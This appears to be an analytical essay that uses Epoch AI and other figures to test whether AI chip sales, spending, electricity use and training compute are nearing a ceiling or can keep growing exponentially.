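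A quarterly table that Epoch AI published in January 2026 shows the difference. The sums below cover only Nvidia and Google because the table leaves out other chipmakers before 2024.

| Quarter | Sold in the quarter (millions of H100-equivalents) | Growth over the year | Sold to date (millions) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | 0.39 | – | 1.04 | – |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 1.02 | 2.6-fold | 4.10 | 4.0-fold |
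| Third quarter of 2025 | 3.17 | 3.1-fold | 13.5 | 3.3-fold |

Sales growth picked up slightly while growth in the stock slowed. The slowing is probably a little exaggerated, because the stock totals leave out chips from before 2022. Later estimates also show the stock's growth approaching sales growth. In 2025 the stock of all makers' chips tripled while new installations grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI. In the latest year it has figures for, the stock grew 2.6-fold.

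The total stock of AI computing power is easy to confuse with quarterly sales. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives global capacity as 17.1 million H100-equivalents after growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity figure is a stock, but the growth rate comes from a trend that Epoch AI fitted to quarterly sales. Epoch AI fitted a single exponential to the whole period, so the rate averages the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed.

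### Is the market halfway to its ceiling?

Sixfold growth is a relative growth rate of ln 6, or 1.79 a year, and 2.5-fold growth is ln 2.5, or 0.92. Suppose that quarterly sales follow a logistic curve and that 1.79 was the early rate, r. Then g = r(1 − p) gives

p = 1 − 0.92/1.79 = 0.49

Sales would be at about half their ceiling and could only double once more.

The steady growth in AI computing power since 2024 contradicts a logistic curve with r = 1.79 that reaches 49% of its ceiling in mid-2026. The percentage growth rate on such a curve would fall continuously before that point.

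| Growth in quarterly sales | Logistic curve | Steady exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 5.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 3.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Mid-2026 to mid-2027 | 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold |

A logistic curve with its halfway point at the start of 2024, when growth slowed, doesn't fit either. Sales could at most have doubled between then and mid-2026, but they grew about tenfold, at 2.5-fold a year.

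The years before the surge don't fit a logistic curve either. In Epoch AI's table, Nvidia's quarterly sales rose only 8% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, from 71,000 to 77,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The percentage growth rate therefore rose before it fell, whereas in a plain logistic curve it only falls. A surge followed by an exponential fits the record much better, although choosing the break after seeing the data always improves the fit.

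There may still be a ceiling, but the drop from 1.79 to 0.92 is almost no help in estimating where it is.

### How far can spending grow?

Computing power equals spending multiplied by computing power per dollar, so their relative growth rates add. In Epoch AI's table, the cost of all the AI chips sold rose from about $29 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $51 billion a year later, or 1.8-fold. Computing power per dollar rose 1.6-fold, helped by a new generation of Nvidia chips. Multiplying the two gives 2.9-fold growth in computing power.

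The largest buyers' budgets are growing at a similar pace. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), these four companies spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025. The plans for 2026 that Fortune lists in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) add up to as much as $740 billion. That would be 1.8 times the 2025 total, a relative growth rate of 0.59 a year.

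Suppose that US national income is $32 trillion in 2026 and grows by 0.05 a year in money terms. The four companies' spending is then 2.3% of it, and this share grows by 0.59 − 0.05 = 0.54 a year. The time until it reaches some maximum share is

ln(maximum share/2.3%)/0.54

| Assumed maximum share | Date reached | Yearly spending by then | Quarterly chip sales, compared with mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
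| 5% | Late 2027 | $1.7 trillion | 3.7 times |
| 10% | Early 2029 | $3.7 trillion | 12 times |
| 20% | Mid-2030 | $7.8 trillion | 39 times |

Each doubling of the assumed share delays the date by ln 2/0.54 years, or about 15 months, just as a higher ceiling on a logistic curve goes with a later inflection date. The date is therefore fairly insensitive to the assumed share, but the computing power reached by then more than triples with each doubling. The date is more sensitive to the growth rate. If spending grew only 1.4-fold a year, it would not reach 10% until 2031.

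The calculation is rough because some of this money goes to things other than AI, other companies buy AI chips too, and the four invest outside the United States. But it shows that spending can't grow at its present rate for another decade. Epoch AI similarly argues that AI investment is nearing $1 trillion a year, and that faster growth in computing power would require a dramatic change in the economy.

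Computing power would keep growing after spending on it reached its maximum share of national income, because income would still rise and a dollar would buy more computing power each year. If sales of computing power now grow 2.5-fold a year while spending grows 1.8-fold, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much as a year earlier. If that continued with spending at a fixed share of income, sales would still grow almost 1.5-fold a year. The log plot would bend to a gentler slope and then straighten, but a logistic curve fitted around the bend would wrongly show a ceiling.

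Companies may run short of cash well before their spending reaches any limit set by national income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. This need not slow growth in 2026, because companies can also borrow or sell shares. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on the leading developers.

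### Electricity

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the maximum power draw of all the AI chips sold by about the end of 2025 at over 10 gigawatts. Servers, cooling and other equipment roughly double this, to at least 20 gigawatts.

Electrical power is growing more slowly than computing power because chips are getting more efficient. Based on the figures in Epoch AI's table, the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 did about 1.4 times as many operations per watt as those sold a year earlier. Efficiency has risen at nearly the same rate in data centres. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every 7 months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every 10 months. Computing capacity therefore doubles 1.71 times a year and power 1.2 times. The difference is 0.51 doublings, so computing per watt grows 1.4-fold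 a year.

If the stock of computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, its power use will therefore grow about 1.9-fold a year (2.6/1.4). Starting from 20 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, it would pass 100 gigawatts in the second half of 2028 and 200 gigawatts a little over a year later. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts on average. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone there.

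Power companies could hardly supply that much electricity from existing plants. Electricity therefore limits growth at about the same time as spending, although new power stations would raise the limit. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the stock of computing power grows 25-fold, from 4 million to 100 million H100-equivalents, but because of efficiency gains its electricity needs grow only 12-fold, from 5 to 62 gigawatts.

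### Chip factories and construction times

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the shortage in 2025 was in later stages of production, namely making the fast memory and joining it to processors in one package.

Figures for this packaging show that a fitted ceiling can mislead. Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* reproduces Morgan Stanley's estimates of how much of TSMC's packaging capacity goes to Nvidia. The estimates are 53, 200, 425 and 595 for 2023 to 2026, and the last two are projections. Annual growth falls from 3.8-fold to 2.1-fold and then 1.4-fold, so the series looks very much like a logistic curve.

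On a logistic curve, the reciprocal of the level, 1/x, approaches 1/K, where K is the ceiling, and the gap between them shrinks by the same factor every year. From 2024 to 2025, 1/x falls by 0.00265, and from 2025 to 2026 by 0.00067, about a quarter as much. If every later fall is also a quarter of the one before, the remaining falls add up to 0.00023. 1/K is then 0.00145, which puts K at about 690, only 16% above the figure for 2026.

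The calculation fits three adjustable numbers to three points, so it must match them exactly, and two of the points are projections. It also leaves out other customers and how much computing power fits into a package. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled its shipments of computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from the shift to more powerful chips.

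Longer construction times could gradually slow growth, even without a fixed ceiling on computing power. Epoch AI imagines developers expanding tenfold at a time and checking after each step whether to continue. They could once rent the computing power they needed, but larger steps require new data centres and chip factories, which take longer to build. The present growth rate of 2.5-fold a year amounts to a tenfold step every two and a half years. If each step took four years, growth would fall to 1.8-fold a year.

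### When useful capacity outgrows the hardware

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic capacity, but memory speed often limits AI models in use. To write text, a model must reread its stored parameters for each new token. Each batch of requests takes roughly as long as the arithmetic or the data movement, whichever is longer.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long a rack of 72 Nvidia chips spends on arithmetic and on moving data when it runs Kimi K2.6, an open model. With B requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the arithmetic takes 1.5B milliseconds and moving the data takes 869 + 0.5B milliseconds. At 100 requests, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and moving the data takes 919, so doubling the speed of the memory would double the rate of output, but faster arithmetic would gain nothing. The arithmetic becomes the limit only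 above about 870 requests.

A newer chip can therefore be far more useful than its H100-equivalents suggest. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) uses an index that also covers memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power measured in the usual way. Each H100-equivalent became about 1.8 times as useful for this work. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow, since much of the gain came from a change of chip generation. Still, the difference between the two rates shows that growth in hardware can slow without slowing growth in what people can do with it.

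Demand doesn't seem to be running out either. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens people wanted at current prices was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figures are very uncertain, but the gap is large. The air speed record stopped rising partly because nobody would pay for faster aircraft, whereas AI companies are struggling to get enough chips.

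### Training runs and a developer's share

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The largest known run, for Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. At fivefold growth a year, a run 16 months after that release would have used more than 4 × 10^27. No run of that size is publicly known, but this may only mean that developers have disclosed less about their newer models.

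Training runs can grow faster than the world's computing power only by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million worldwide. It had quadrupled its computing power in each of the two preceding years, and used about half of it for research and training.

An H100 does about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second at its peak. If a training run gets a third of this, OpenAI's research half could have supplied

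850,000 × 2 × 10^15 × (1/3) × 10^7 ≈ 6 × 10^27 operations

in four months, which is about 10^7 seconds. The fivefold trend from Grok 4 gives about 1.1 × 10^27 for the end of 2025, so the largest possible run was roughly five times the trend.

If OpenAI's computing power kept quadrupling each year, the trend would take more than seven years to use up this margin. If it grew only 2.5-fold a year, like world chip sales, the margin would last until about mid-2028. After that, training runs could grow no faster than the developer's own computing power, unless they became longer or more efficient. The real limit would come sooner, because researchers also need chips for experiments, which may be a cause of the recent speed-up in AI progress. For now, developers can afford to increase their share of the world's computing power. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x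 per year* (2026) that OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling each year while Anthropic's is quadrupling, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.
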